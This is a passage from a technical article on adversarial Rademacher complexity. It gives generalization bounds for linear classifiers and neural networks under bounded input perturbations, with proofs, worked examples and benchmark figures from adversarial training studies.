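# Adversarial Rademacher complexity: generalization bounds for linear classifiers and neural networks under attack

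## Robust risk, the generalization gap and Rademacher complexity

Adversarial Rademacher complexity, a quantity from statistical learning theory, bounds how much worse a classifier under attack can do on new data than on its training data. The attacks are small changes to an input, often too small for a person to notice, which an adversary picks to make the classifier err. Adversarial training, the standard defence, fits the model to training examples perturbed in this way. Justin Khim and Po-Ling Loh introduced the quantity in 2018. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) introduced it independently.

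### The gap in practice

Yin and colleagues were responding in part to the poor generalization of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten categories. Aleksander Madry and colleagues had trained a residual network on it against projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that repeatedly makes small changes to the pixels to raise the loss. In the figures that Yin and colleagues cite, the network reached about 96% accuracy on attacked training images but 47% on attacked test images. This gap of about 49 percentage points is much larger than the gap without an attacker.

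Newer methods have narrowed the gap, partly because their models fit the training set less closely. In *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe an intermediate stage with roughly 80% robust accuracy in training and 60% in testing. For the latest comparison, in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one architecture with eight methods and measured accuracy against ten steps of PGD. The training figures in the table below are the reported test figures plus the reported gap. The attack radius is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value, where pixel values range from 0 to 1.

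| Data set | Attack radius | Smallest gap of the eight (training, test) | Largest gap of the eight (training, test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 2.86 points (64.73%, 61.87%) | 10.36 points (68.23%, 57.87%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 3.12 points (40.41%, 37.29%) | 15.67 points (49.10%, 33.43%) |
| ImageNet-1K | 4/255 | 8.72 points (56.63%, 47.91%) | 19.72 points (64.24%, 44.52%) |

The best CIFAR-10 model in the table misclassifies 38% of attacked test images and 35% of attacked training images. The gap is therefore a small part of its test error, whereas in 2018 it was nearly all of the test error. But a small gap doesn't mean that a model is good. In the same experiments, a VGG-16, an older convolutional design, had a gap of only 1.21 points but correctly classified just 47.03% of test images under AutoAttack, a stronger ensemble of attacks.

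Training length and the amount of data strongly affect the robust generalization gap. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) trained a network on CIFAR-10 alone for 400 epochs (passes through the data). Its robust test accuracy peaked early at 55.66% and then fell to 46.47%, while the training loss kept falling towards zero, a pattern known as robust overfitting. They report a final gap of nearly 60 points, but with a test accuracy of 46.47% the gap can be at most 53.5. When they added a million synthetic images from a diffusion model, robust test accuracy barely declined, from a peak of 64.67% to 64.50% at the end, and robust training accuracy was lower than before. More synthetic data has since raised test accuracy further. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) reach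 72.03% against AutoAttack with 50 million such images, compared with 55.27% for plain adversarial training of a different architecture.

A network's behavior late in training looks a lot like memorization. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, took the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 training images and trained one model with them and one without. The first reached up to 100% robust accuracy on those images, and the second scored 0%. Selection partly explains the 0%, since they chose images that models kept getting wrong, but it is a weaker explanation for the 100%. Dropping the hardest 10,000 images also raised robust test accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36%. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, found a similar set of difficult images. They trained sixty ResNet-18 models, using six methods and ten random seeds,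 and stopped each at its best epoch. All sixty misclassified the same 5,217 training images under attack. For a much wider network, the number was 1,559.

### Robust loss, robust risk and the gap

Let $\ell(f(x),y)$ be the loss of a classifier $f$ on an input $x$ with true label $y$. An attacker who may move $x$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in the $\ell_r$ norm can raise this to the robust loss

$$\tilde\ell(f(x),y)=\max_{\|x'-x\|_r\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x'),y).$$

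The inputs $x'$ that satisfy the constraint make up the perturbation set. For images, the usual choice is $r=\infty$, which allows every pixel to change simultaneously by up to $\varepsilon$.

The robust population risk $\tilde R(f)$ is the expected robust loss on a fresh example, and the robust empirical risk $\tilde R_n(f)$ is the average robust loss over the $n$ training examples. The robust generalization gap is $\tilde R(f)-\tilde R_n(f)$. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, each risk is one minus the robust accuracy, and the gap is the drop in accuracy reported in the table above.

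The robust accuracies in the table only approximate the quantities in the theory. Nobody can compute the maximum loss over perturbations exactly for a large network, and PGD finds a bad perturbation, but not necessarily the worst one. The reported accuracies are therefore somewhat too high on both the training and test sets, and the reported gap may be too large or too small.

### Fitting random signs

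Rademacher complexity measures how easily a class of functions can fit noise. Attach to each of the $n$ examples an independent random sign $\sigma_i$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. For a class $\mathcal H$ and a sample $S$, define

$$\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal H)=\mathbb E_\sigma\left[\sup_{h\in\mathcal H}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,h(x_i,y_i)\right].$$

For each draw of the signs, the supremum is the highest correlation with them that functions in the class can reach. The signs are random noise, so any correlation comes from the flexibility of the class.

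The Rademacher complexity can be computed by hand for the class of linear functions $x\mapsto\langle w,x\rangle$ with $\|w\|_2\le M$ on the two points $x_1=(1,0)$ and $x_2=(0,1)$. The sum inside the supremum is $\langle w,(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)\rangle$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its largest value is $M\|(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)\|_2=M\sqrt2$, reached when $w$ has norm $M$ and points along the sign vector. All four sign patterns give this value, so the average is also $M\sqrt2$, and dividing by $n=2$ gives a complexity of $M/\sqrt2$, or about $0.71M$.

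If both points are instead at $(1,0)$, the maximum is $2M$ when the signs are equal. When the signs are opposite, the two terms cancel and the maximum is 0, because a function has the same value at both points. The average over the four sign patterns is $M$, so the complexity drops to $M/2$.

The complexity also depends on the norm that bounds the weights. If the two distinct points stay the same but the constraint is $\|w\|_1\le M$, the largest inner product is $M$ times the dual norm of the sign vector $(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$, which is the sign vector's largest inner product with a vector of $\ell_1$ norm 1. The dual of $\ell_1$ is $\ell_\infty$, and the sign vector has $\ell_\infty$ norm 1, so the complexity is again $M/2$.

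For $n$ points of Euclidean length at most $B$ and the constraint $\|w\|_2\le M$, the same calculation gives an upper bound of $MB/\sqrt n$. The two distinct points attain this bound.

Adversarial Rademacher complexity (ARC) is the Rademacher complexity of the class $\tilde{\mathcal H}$ of robust losses:

$$\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal H})=\mathbb E_\sigma\left[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\max_{\|x'-x_i\|_r\le\varepsilon}\ell(f(x'),y_i)\right].$$

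The sign $\sigma_i$ multiplies the maximum, so a classifier makes this sum large if the attacker can cause a large loss at the examples with $\sigma_i=+1$ but only a small one at those with $\sigma_i=-1$.

### The theorem that bounds the gap

Suppose the loss takes values in $[0,C]$ and the $n$ examples are independent draws from one distribution. Then for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in the class satisfies

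$$\tilde R(f)\le\tilde R_n(f)+2\,\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal H})+3C\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

Xiao and colleagues give this form. Yin and colleagues multiply the complexity by the range of the loss, but this extra factor is unnecessary because the complexity of the losses already grows with their range.

The theorem predates adversarial training. Its proof starts from the largest generalization gap of any function in the class. Replacing one training example changes this gap by at most $C/n$, so it stays close to its mean with high probability. The proof bounds the mean by replacing the population risk with the average loss on a second sample of the same size. Swapping the $i$-th examples of the two samples flips the sign of the difference between their losses but doesn't change its distribution, so random signs can be inserted without changing the expectation. Each sample then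 contributes one Rademacher complexity, giving the factor of 2. The last step replaces the expected complexity with the one computed on the actual sample, which raises the factor in the confidence term to 3.

These steps require only that the examples be independent and the functions take values in $[0,C]$. For a fixed $f$, the robust loss depends only on the single example $(x,y)$, and it lies in $[0,C]$ because it is a maximum of values in $[0,C]$. So the theorem also holds for robust losses, with added tildes as the only change. The argument would fail if the attacker had to share a single budget across all the inputs, because the loss on one example would then depend on the others.

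With 50,000 examples, $C=1$ and $\delta=0.01$, the confidence term is about 0.022, or 2.2 percentage points, and the rest of the bound on the generalization gap comes from the ARC. If a class is rich enough to produce any pattern of robust errors on the sample, then for each draw of the signs, some member errs exactly where $\sigma_i=+1$. Half the signs are positive on average, so the ARC is $1/2$. The theorem doubles this to 1, so its bound on the robust error exceeds 100%. Lee and colleagues point to earlier evidence that networks can memorize adversarial training examples even when the labels are random, so the ARC of the class of all networks of a realistic size is close to $1/2$. A useful bound therefore needs a smaller class, usually obtained by capping the norms of the weights.

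Researchers don't compute the complexity directly, because the supremum runs over every network in the class. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) calls exact computation infeasible for current models. Instead, they derive upper bounds, most of them using the same few tools.

### Contraction and the ramp loss

Talagrand's contraction lemma removes the loss function from the problem. A function $\phi$ is $L_\phi$-Lipschitz if moving its argument by $t$ moves its value by at most $L_\phi t$. The lemma states that applying such a $\phi$ to every function in a class multiplies the Rademacher complexity by at most $L_\phi$. This constant appears in the bound, so errors in it matter. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) corrects the constants for the sigmoid and softmax functions, which the literature had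 put at 1, to $1/4$ and $1/2$ respectively.

With two classes, labels $y=\pm1$ and a loss $\phi(yf(x))$ that never increases as $yf(x)$ grows, the attacker's best move is to make $yf(x')$ as small as possible. Hence

$$\max_{x'}\phi(yf(x'))=\phi\left(\min_{x'}yf(x')\right),\qquad \mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal H})\le L_\phi\,\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal F}),$$

where $\tilde{\mathcal F}$ contains the functions $(x,y)\mapsto\min_{x'}yf(x')$, with $x'$ ranging over the perturbation set. Contraction strips off the loss but leaves the attacker in place. In the ordinary theory the labels disappear at this point too, since $\sigma_iy_i$ is just another random sign. The minimum blocks that step, because the minimum of $-f$ is minus the maximum of $f$. For linear classifiers one can solve the minimum and get the ARC almost exactly, with a term that grows with the input dimension for most choices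 of norm.

Contraction needs a Lipschitz loss, and the loss people care about, 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, jumps. The ramp loss is the usual repair. For a chosen $\gamma>0$ it equals 1 when $t\le0$, falls in a straight line to 0 at $t=\gamma$, and stays at 0 from there on. Its Lipschitz constant is $1/\gamma$. It is never below the error indicator, and never above the indicator that $t$ is less than $\gamma$. Putting it into the theorem gives a margin bound: with probability at least $1-\delta$,

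$$\Pr\left[\min_{x'}yf(x')\le0\right]\le\frac{\#\{i:\min_{x'}y_if(x')<\gamma\}}{n}+\frac2\gamma\,\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal F})+3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The left side is the robust test error. The first term on the right counts the training examples that the attacker can push to within $\gamma$ of an error. A larger $\gamma$ shrinks the complexity term but raises this count. With $K$ classes, the margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, and the bound has the same form but also depends on $K$. The bound assumes that $\gamma$ is fixed before seeing the data, but a standard argument over a grid of values allows $\gamma$ to be chosen afterwards and adds only a small logarithmic term.

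Doubling $w$ in a linear classifier doubles the weight norm without changing any prediction, so the norm alone cannot measure generalization. The ratio $M/\gamma$ avoids this problem because every margin doubles too. For a linear classifier without an attacker, with $M=B=1$, $n=50{,}000$ and $\gamma=0.1$, the complexity term is about 0.09. This gives an informative bound on the test error, equal to the fraction of training examples with a small margin plus about nine percentage points for complexity and two for confidence.

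### Covering numbers and Dudley's integral

The supremum over an infinite class is hard to bound directly, so we use a cover to replace it with a maximum over a finite list. The distance between two functions is the root mean square of their difference on the sample. A $\zeta$-cover is a set of functions such that every member of the class lies within $\zeta$ of one of them, and the covering number $N(\zeta)$ is the size of the smallest such set. A list of $N$ functions of root-mean-square size at most $c$ has Rademacher complexity at most $c\sqrt{2\log N/n}$. The complexity of the whole class is then at most $\zeta+c\sqrt{2\log N(\zeta)/n}$, where the first term bounds the distance to the cover and the second bounds the complexity of the cover.

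The logarithm makes this workable, since a class may need an astronomically large cover and still have a modest complexity. But a single radius $\zeta$ wastes a lot. A coarse cover leaves a large first term, a fine one a large second term. Dudley's integral uses covers of every radius together. It approximates each function by a chain of ever closer neighbours and pays, at each link, only for the short step between them:

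$$\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal H)\le\inf_{\alpha>0}\left(4\alpha+\frac{12}{\sqrt n}\int_\alpha^{c}\sqrt{\log N(\zeta)}\,d\zeta\right).$$

Dudley's integral can give a much smaller bound than the best single radius. Suppose $\log N(\zeta)$ grows like $A/\zeta^2$, as it does for norm-bounded linear functions. The best single radius then gives a bound that shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$. In Dudley's integral, the integrand is $\sqrt A/\zeta$, which integrates to a logarithm, so the bound shrinks like $\sqrt{A/n}$ up to a logarithmic factor. Halving the bound takes sixteen times the data with a single radius and about four times with Dudley's integral.

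### Two standard bounds for networks

Covers lead to one of the two results against which people usually judge a bound for deep networks. Peter Bartlett, Dylan Foster and Matus Telgarsky proved it in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks* (2017), for ordinary losses with no attacker. Take a network with weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_L$ and 1-Lipschitz activations, on inputs of length at most $B$. Let $s_j$ be the spectral norm of $W_j$, the most by which it can stretch a vector, and let $b_j$ be the sum of the Euclidean lengths of its rows. Up to constants and logarithms, the test error exceeds the fraction of training examples with margin below $\gamma$ by at most

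$$\frac{B}{\gamma\sqrt n}\left(\prod_{j=1}^Ls_j\right)\left(\sum_{j=1}^L\left(\frac{b_j}{s_j}\right)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2}$$

plus a confidence term. The width of the network enters explicitly only through a logarithm, though wide layers may have large $b_j$. In the full statement one may subtract a fixed reference matrix, such as the initial weights, from each $W_j$ before computing $b_j$.

Noah Golowich, Alexander Rakhlin and Ohad Shamir took the other route in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks* (2018) and peeled the network apart one layer at a time. For networks with a single output, ReLU activations and Frobenius norms $\|W_j\|_F\le M_j$ (the Frobenius norm is the root of the sum of squared entries), they proved

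$$\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F)\le\frac{B\left(\sqrt{2L\log2}+1\right)\prod_{j=1}^LM_j}{\sqrt n}.$$

An earlier peeling bound by Behnam Neyshabur and colleagues has a factor of order $2^L$, while the factor in this bound grows roughly as $\sqrt L$. For ten layers, the factors are 1,024 and 4.7.

These two results show what the same methods give without an attacker, so they serve as baselines. If a bound on the ARC has the same form with $B+\varepsilon$ in place of $B$, the attack has almost no effect on the analysis. Any additional factor of width or dimension is either a real effect of the attack or slack in the proof.

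A bound can match its benchmark and still be uninformative. For a ten-layer network whose layers each have Frobenius norm 3, the product of the norms is 59,049. With 50,000 examples, the bound of Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir is about $1{,}250B$. The margin bound doubles this and divides by $\gamma$, so it drops below 1 only if $\gamma$ exceeds about $2{,}500B$. If the nine hidden matrices have spectral norm 2, the network's output cannot exceed $2^9\cdot3\cdot B=1{,}536B$, so no achievable margin would bring the bound below 1. A norm-based bound may still rank networks correctly when its value is too large to be informative, and in the experiments of Xiao and colleagues larger weight norms accompanied larger robust gaps.

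### One bound for every function in the class

Part of the excess arises because the theorem holds for all functions in the class at once, so its right-hand side has to cover the function with the largest gap, even if no training procedure would ever find it. Yin and colleagues note that this largest gap is of the same order as the Rademacher complexity. For one particular trained network, the complexity gives only an upper bound on the gap.

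One can tighten the class after training by setting the caps to the norms the network reached, which again adds a logarithmic term to the bound. The class still contains every other network with those norms, including any that memorized the sample, so the bound is coarse. In Wang and colleagues' training run without synthetic data, robust test accuracy fell by nine points between the early network and the final one while the training loss approached zero. Any norm cap loose enough to admit both networks gives them the same complexity term.

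The lower bounds are limited for the same reason. If the ARC of a class is large, some classifier in the class has a large robust gap, but adversarial training may or may not produce such a classifier.

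## Linear classifiers under ℓ∞ attacks and the dimension factor

For a linear classifier, the attacker's best perturbation has a simple formula. Yin and colleagues used it to determine the ARC under $\ell_\infty$ attacks up to a constant factor, and found a term that usually grows with the input dimension. They took this as evidence that robust generalization is hard. The theorem is correct, but how much it implies about images depends on what one holds fixed as the dimension grows.

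### The worst-case margin

A linear classifier predicts the sign of $\langle w,x\rangle$, so an example with label $y$ has margin $y\langle w,x\rangle$. The attacker adds a vector $\delta$ whose coordinates all lie between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, which changes the margin by $\sum_j y\,w_j\delta_j$. Each coordinate can move independently of the others, so the attacker minimizes each term of this sum separately. The best choice is $\delta_j=-\varepsilon y\,\mathrm{sgn}(w_j)$, which contributes $-\varepsilon|w_j|$. Adding up the coordinates gives

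$$\min_{\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}y\langle w,x'\rangle=y\langle w,x\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_1.$$

An $\ell_\infty$ attack of size $\varepsilon$ lowers the margin of every example by $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, where $w$ is the weight vector, whichever norm the learner chose to cap. For example, if a classifier for 28 × 28 images gives each of the 784 pixels a weight of $1/28$, its weights have an $\ell_2$ norm of 1 and an $\ell_1$ norm of 28, so an attack with $\varepsilon=0.1$ lowers every margin by 2.8. A weight vector whose only nonzero entry is 1 has the same $\ell_2$ norm, but the same attack lowers its margins by only 0.1.

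### The theorem and its proof

Let $\mathcal F$ be the class of linear functions with $\|w\|_p\le M$, let $\tilde{\mathcal F}$ be the class of their worst-case margins, and let $q$ be the dual exponent, so that $1/p+1/q=1$. Yin and colleagues proved that for some universal constant $c$ between 0 and 1,

$$\max\left\{\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F),\;c\,\frac{\varepsilon M d^{1/q}}{\sqrt n}\right\}\le\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal F})\le\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F)+\frac{\varepsilon M d^{1/q}}{\sqrt n}.$$

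The ARC is therefore never below the standard complexity. The dimension factor $d^{1/q}$ is $\sqrt d$ for $\ell_2$-bounded weights and 1 for $\ell_1$-bounded weights. The upper and lower bounds match up to a constant, because the larger of two numbers is at least half their sum. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) extends the theorem to other attack norms and gives explicit constants. The attack term has a factor of $1/2$ in its upper bound and $1/(2\sqrt2)$ in its lower bound.

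For the proof, fix the random signs and write

$$u=\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_iy_ix_i,\qquad v=\varepsilon\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i,\qquad S(u,v)=\sup_{\|w\|_p\le M}\big(\langle w,u\rangle-v\|w\|_1\big).$$

Substituting the worst-case margin into the definition of Rademacher complexity gives $\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal F})=\frac1n\mathbb E\,S(u,v)$, where the expectation is over the signs. Without an attack, $v=0$ and the supremum is $M\|u\|_q$ by the definition of the dual norm, so $\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F)=\frac Mn\mathbb E\|u\|_q$.

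The upper bound follows because the supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema:

$$S(u,v)\le M\|u\|_q+\sup_{\|w\|_p\le M}\big(-v\|w\|_1\big).$$

If $v\ge0$, the last supremum is 0, reached at $w=0$. If $v<0$, it is $|v|$ times the largest $\ell_1$ norm in the class, which is $Md^{1/q}$ and is reached when all the weights have equal size. Since the distribution of $v$ is symmetric, the expected supremum is $\frac12Md^{1/q}\,\mathbb E|v|$. The sum of $n$ random signs has root mean square $\sqrt n$, so $\mathbb E|v|\le\varepsilon\sqrt n$. Dividing by $n$ gives an upper bound of $\varepsilon Md^{1/q}/(2\sqrt n)$.

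For the lower bound, pair each sign vector with its negative, which is equally likely. Negating the signs turns $u$ into $-u$ and $v$ into $-v$. Replacing $w$ by $-w$ in the supremum then gives

$$S(-u,-v)=\sup_{\|w\|_p\le M}\big(\langle w,u\rangle+v\|w\|_1\big).$$

The terms in $v$ cancel when the two suprema are added, so

$$S(u,v)+S(-u,-v)\ge\sup_{\|w\|_p\le M}2\langle w,u\rangle=2M\|u\|_q.$$

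Averaging over all pairs gives $\mathfrak R_S(\tilde{\mathcal F})\ge\mathfrak R_S(\mathcal F)$.

The same pairs give the attack term. When $v$ is negative, taking weights of equal size whose signs agree with those of $u$ gives $S(u,v)\ge|v|Md^{1/q}$. When $v$ is positive, $S(u,v)\ge0$ because $w=0$ is in the class. The average over a pair is therefore at least $\frac12|v|Md^{1/q}$. Khintchine's inequality for sums of random signs gives $\mathbb E|v|\ge\varepsilon\sqrt{n/2}$, and dividing by $n$ completes the proof.

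This pairing argument is due to Awasthi and colleagues. Yin and colleagues also average over opposite signs, but they first replace the supremum with a formula that is not always correct. The best $w_j$ has the same sign as $u_j$, so coordinate $j$ contributes $|w_j|(|u_j|-v)$. If $v$ exceeds $|u_j|$, this is negative for any nonzero weight and the best choice is $w_j=0$. Hence

$$S(u,v)=M\,\big\|(|u|-v)_+\big\|_q,$$

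where the absolute value and the positive part apply to each coordinate. The paper's identity (10) has $M\|u-v\,\mathrm{sgn}(u)\|_q$ instead, which puts $v-|u_j|$ where the correct formula has 0. In one dimension with $u=1$ and $v=2$, the supremum of $w-2|w|$ is 0, but the identity gives $M$. Their expression is thus only an upper bound whenever $v$ exceeds some $|u_j|$. This is enough for the upper half of the theorem. The lower half needs an equality, and the pairing argument repairs it without changing the result.

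Khim and Loh (2018), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, reached a similar upper bound without any factor of $d$. They cap two norms of the weights at once. If $\|w\|_2\le M_2$, $\|w\|_1\le M_1$ and every input has length at most $B$, their bound under an $\ell_\infty$ attack is

$$\frac{M_2B}{\sqrt n}+\frac{\varepsilon M_1}{2\sqrt n}.$$

The factor $d^{1/q}$ appears only when one bounds the $\ell_p$ norm alone and then considers the largest $\ell_1$ norm that bound allows. Khim and Loh, who have no lower bound, concluded that perturbations have "somewhat limited effects" on generalization, while the other group drew nearly the opposite conclusion from almost the same inequality.

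### The size of the attack term

The table below evaluates the attack term for $d=784$, $\varepsilon=0.1$, $M=1$ and $n=10{,}000$.

| Cap on the weights | Upper bound, Yin and colleagues | Upper bound, Awasthi and colleagues | Lower bound, Awasthi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\|w\|_2\le1$ | 0.028 | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| $\|w\|_1\le1$ | 0.001 | 0.0005 | 0.00035 |

An $\ell_1$ cap of 1 makes the attack term 28 times smaller than an $\ell_2$ cap of 1 does, but it also excludes most of the vectors with $\|w\|_2\le1$, including the one with 784 equal weights. Admitting all of them requires an $\ell_1$ cap of 28, which brings the attack term back to 0.028. So the $\ell_1$ cap helps only if some good classifier has a small $\ell_1$ norm, which usually means it relies on a few pixels.

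### Is the dimension dependence unavoidable?

Yin and colleagues say in their abstract that the ARC has "an unavoidable dimension dependence" unless the weights have bounded $\ell_1$ norm. This is literally true, since the lower bound holds for every data set. They contrast the ARC with the standard complexity, $\frac Mn\mathbb E\|\sum_i\sigma_ix_i\|_q$, which has no explicit factor of $d$. But for images, the standard complexity depends on $d$ implicitly, because an image with more pixels is a longer vector.

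A calculation not in their paper compares the two terms for $\ell_2$-bounded weights. If pixels have typical (root-mean-square) size $s$, then $\|x\|_2=s\sqrt d$. The standard complexity is at most $Ms\sqrt d/\sqrt n$, and the attack term is at most $M\varepsilon\sqrt d/\sqrt n$. The ratio of the second bound to the first is $\varepsilon/s$, which does not depend on the dimension, the sample size or the weight cap $M$. With $s=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=8/255$, the usual radius for CIFAR-10, the attack adds only about 6% to the standard bound. With the sharper constant of Awasthi and colleagues, it adds about 3%.

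The ratio depends on the data and the attack radius. Images in MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, are mostly black and have a root-mean-square pixel value of about 0.33, so an attack with $\varepsilon=0.1$ gives a ratio of about 30%. The ratio exceeds 1 only when $\varepsilon$ is larger than the root-mean-square pixel value. At a fixed $\varepsilon$, this happens if the dimension grows enough while $\|x\|_2$ stays the same, because the root-mean-square pixel value then shrinks.

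When inputs are sparse, high dimension does make the attack term larger relative to the standard one. Suppose each document is a vector with one coordinate for each of 10,000 words, and about 100 of these are nonzero, with size $s$. Its length is about $10s$. An attacker who may change every coordinate by $\varepsilon$, including those of absent words, can add a vector of length $100\varepsilon$, so the ratio of the two lengths is now about $10\varepsilon/s$.

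In both cases, the $\ell_2$ bound equals $M(B+\varepsilon\sqrt d)/\sqrt n$. This is the standard bound for inputs of length up to $B+\varepsilon\sqrt d$, the greatest length an attacked input could have. *Bridging the Gap* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) calls this larger input norm an unavoidable term in ARC bounds. That wording is more precise because it applies whether $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ is large or small compared with $B$.

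Even the 6% is only an upper limit. The lower bound in the theorem is a maximum, so when the attack term is smaller than the standard complexity, the theorem does not imply that the attack raises the complexity at all. For the points $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ from the previous section, with $\|w\|_2\le M$ and $\varepsilon\le1/2$, it does not. When the two signs differ, $v=0$ and the supremum is $M\sqrt2$. The supremum is $M\sqrt2\,(1-2\varepsilon)$ when both signs are positive and $M\sqrt2\,(1+2\varepsilon)$ when both are negative. These changes cancel in the average, so the ARC is $M/\sqrt2$, the same as without an attacker. It rises only when $\varepsilon$ exceeds $1/2$, the radius at which the attacker can move the two points to the same place.

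The cancellation is also nearly complete for many dense inputs. If the coordinates of $u$ behave like independent Gaussian variables, a second-order expansion gives a relative increase of about $0.18(\varepsilon/s)^2$. For $s=0.5$ and $\varepsilon=8/255$, this is 0.07%. Real pixels are correlated, so the figure is only a rough guide.

The attack still does harm, mostly by lowering the margins. For $\ell_2$-bounded weights, the attacker can lower every margin by up to $\varepsilon M\sqrt d$, but raises the complexity by at most $1/(2\sqrt n)$ times that amount. With 784 equal weights and $\varepsilon=8/255$, each margin falls by 0.88, while for $n=10{,}000$ the complexity rises by at most 0.0044. The attack therefore affects the margin bound mainly by increasing the number of training examples with margin below $\gamma$. The learner can reduce that number by choosing a smaller $\gamma$ or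 larger weights, but either choice raises $M/\gamma$, which multiplies the whole complexity term.

The cap $M$ also depends on the choice of norm. *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) accounts for this by assuming that some linear rule $w^*$ classifies every input correctly, even under attack. It sets the cap to the norm of $w^*$ and compares the resulting bounds when $w^*$ and the inputs are dense or have only $k$ nonzero entries. All nonzero entries have size of order 1. The table below shows how each bound grows under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, leaving out constants and the common factor $1/\sqrt n$.

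| True weights | Inputs | $\ell_1$ cap | $\ell_2$ cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Dense | $d\sqrt{\log d}+\varepsilon d$ | $d+\varepsilon d$ |
| Sparse | Dense | $k\sqrt{\log d}+\varepsilon k$ | $\sqrt{kd}+\varepsilon\sqrt{kd}$ |
| Dense | Sparse | $d\sqrt{\log d}+\varepsilon d$ | $\sqrt{kd}+\varepsilon d$ |
| Sparse | Sparse | $k\sqrt{\log d}+\varepsilon k$ | $k+\varepsilon\sqrt{kd}$ |

With dense weights and dense inputs, the $\ell_2$ bound grows as $d+\varepsilon d$, so the attack increases it by a fraction of order $\varepsilon$, consistent with the 6% calculation. When both are sparse, the two caps do about equally well without an attack, but under attack the $\ell_2$ bound gains a term that grows with $\sqrt d$. If the true weights are dense and the inputs sparse, however, the $\ell_2$ bound is smaller than the $\ell_1$ bound.

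Their simulations show that these bounds don't reliably predict how well a classifier generalizes. They trained linear classifiers by coordinate descent, which favors solutions with a small $\ell_1$ norm, and by gradient descent, which favors a small $\ell_2$ norm. With dense weights and dense inputs in 512 dimensions, the two methods generalized about equally well without an attack. Under attack, when training data were scarce, the robust generalization gap was more than 20 percentage points larger for gradient descent than for coordinate descent, although the two bounds are nearly the same.

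### More than two classes

With $K$ classes, a linear classifier has a weight vector $w_k$ for each class and predicts the class with the highest score $\langle w_k,x\rangle$. The attacker wants some wrong class to overtake the correct one. Applying the two-class formula to each difference $w_y-w_k$ gives the worst-case margin

$$\min_{k\ne y}\big(\langle w_y-w_k,x\rangle-\varepsilon\|w_y-w_k\|_1\big).$$

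Suppose that $\|w_k\|_p\le M$ for every class. Yin and colleagues bound the robust test error by the fraction of training examples with worst-case margin at most $\gamma$, plus the usual confidence term, plus

$$\frac{4KM}{\gamma}\left[\frac{\varepsilon\sqrt K\,d^{1/q}}{\sqrt n}+\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^K\mathbb E\left\|\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}\sigma_ix_i\right\|_q\right].$$

Their theorem has a leading factor of 2 where this expression has 4. Their proof bounds the ARC by $2KM/\gamma$ times the bracket, but the margin bound uses twice the ARC, and the printed theorem omits this doubling.

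The attack term grows as $K\sqrt K$, whereas the paper's bound without an attacker, $\frac{4KM}{\gamma n}\mathbb E\|\sum_i\sigma_ix_i\|_q$, grows as $K$. The factor $K$ arises because the robust loss is a maximum over $K$ classes, and the proof bounds its complexity by the sum of $K$ complexities. The additional $\sqrt K$ arises because the proof groups the training examples by true class and treats each group separately. A group of $n_k$ examples contributes a term proportional to $\sqrt{n_k}$, and these terms add up to as much as $\sqrt{Kn}$.

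The split also inflates the part of the bound that doesn't depend on the attack. With $\ell_2$-bounded weights and equally common classes, setting $\varepsilon=0$ can leave a bound about $\sqrt K$ times larger than the one proved directly without an attacker. The $\sqrt K$ therefore comes from the method of proof and isn't evidence that attacks are worse with many classes. Yin and colleagues have no lower bound for the multi-class case, and say only that the dimension factor appears in their upper bound.

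With ten classes and the values used earlier ($d=784$, $\varepsilon=0.1$, $M=1$, $n=10{,}000$, with an $\ell_2$ cap), these factors raise the attack term to about $3.5/\gamma$, compared with $0.056/\gamma$ for two classes.

*Data-dependent Generalization Bounds for Multi-class Classification* (Lei, Dogan and colleagues, 2017) had already reduced the dependence on $K$ from a square root to a logarithm for a standard multi-class support vector machine without an attacker. *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (Mustafa, Lei and Kloft, 2022) achieved logarithmic dependence under attack as well. It replaces the perturbation set with a finite grid and adds every perturbed copy of each training example to the sample. A bound for ordinary losses then applies to this enlarged sample.

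The grid has a number of points exponential in $d$. The bound depends on the square root of the logarithm of that number, which adds another factor of $\sqrt d$. For matrices of weights with Frobenius norm at most $\Lambda$, their complexity term grows as

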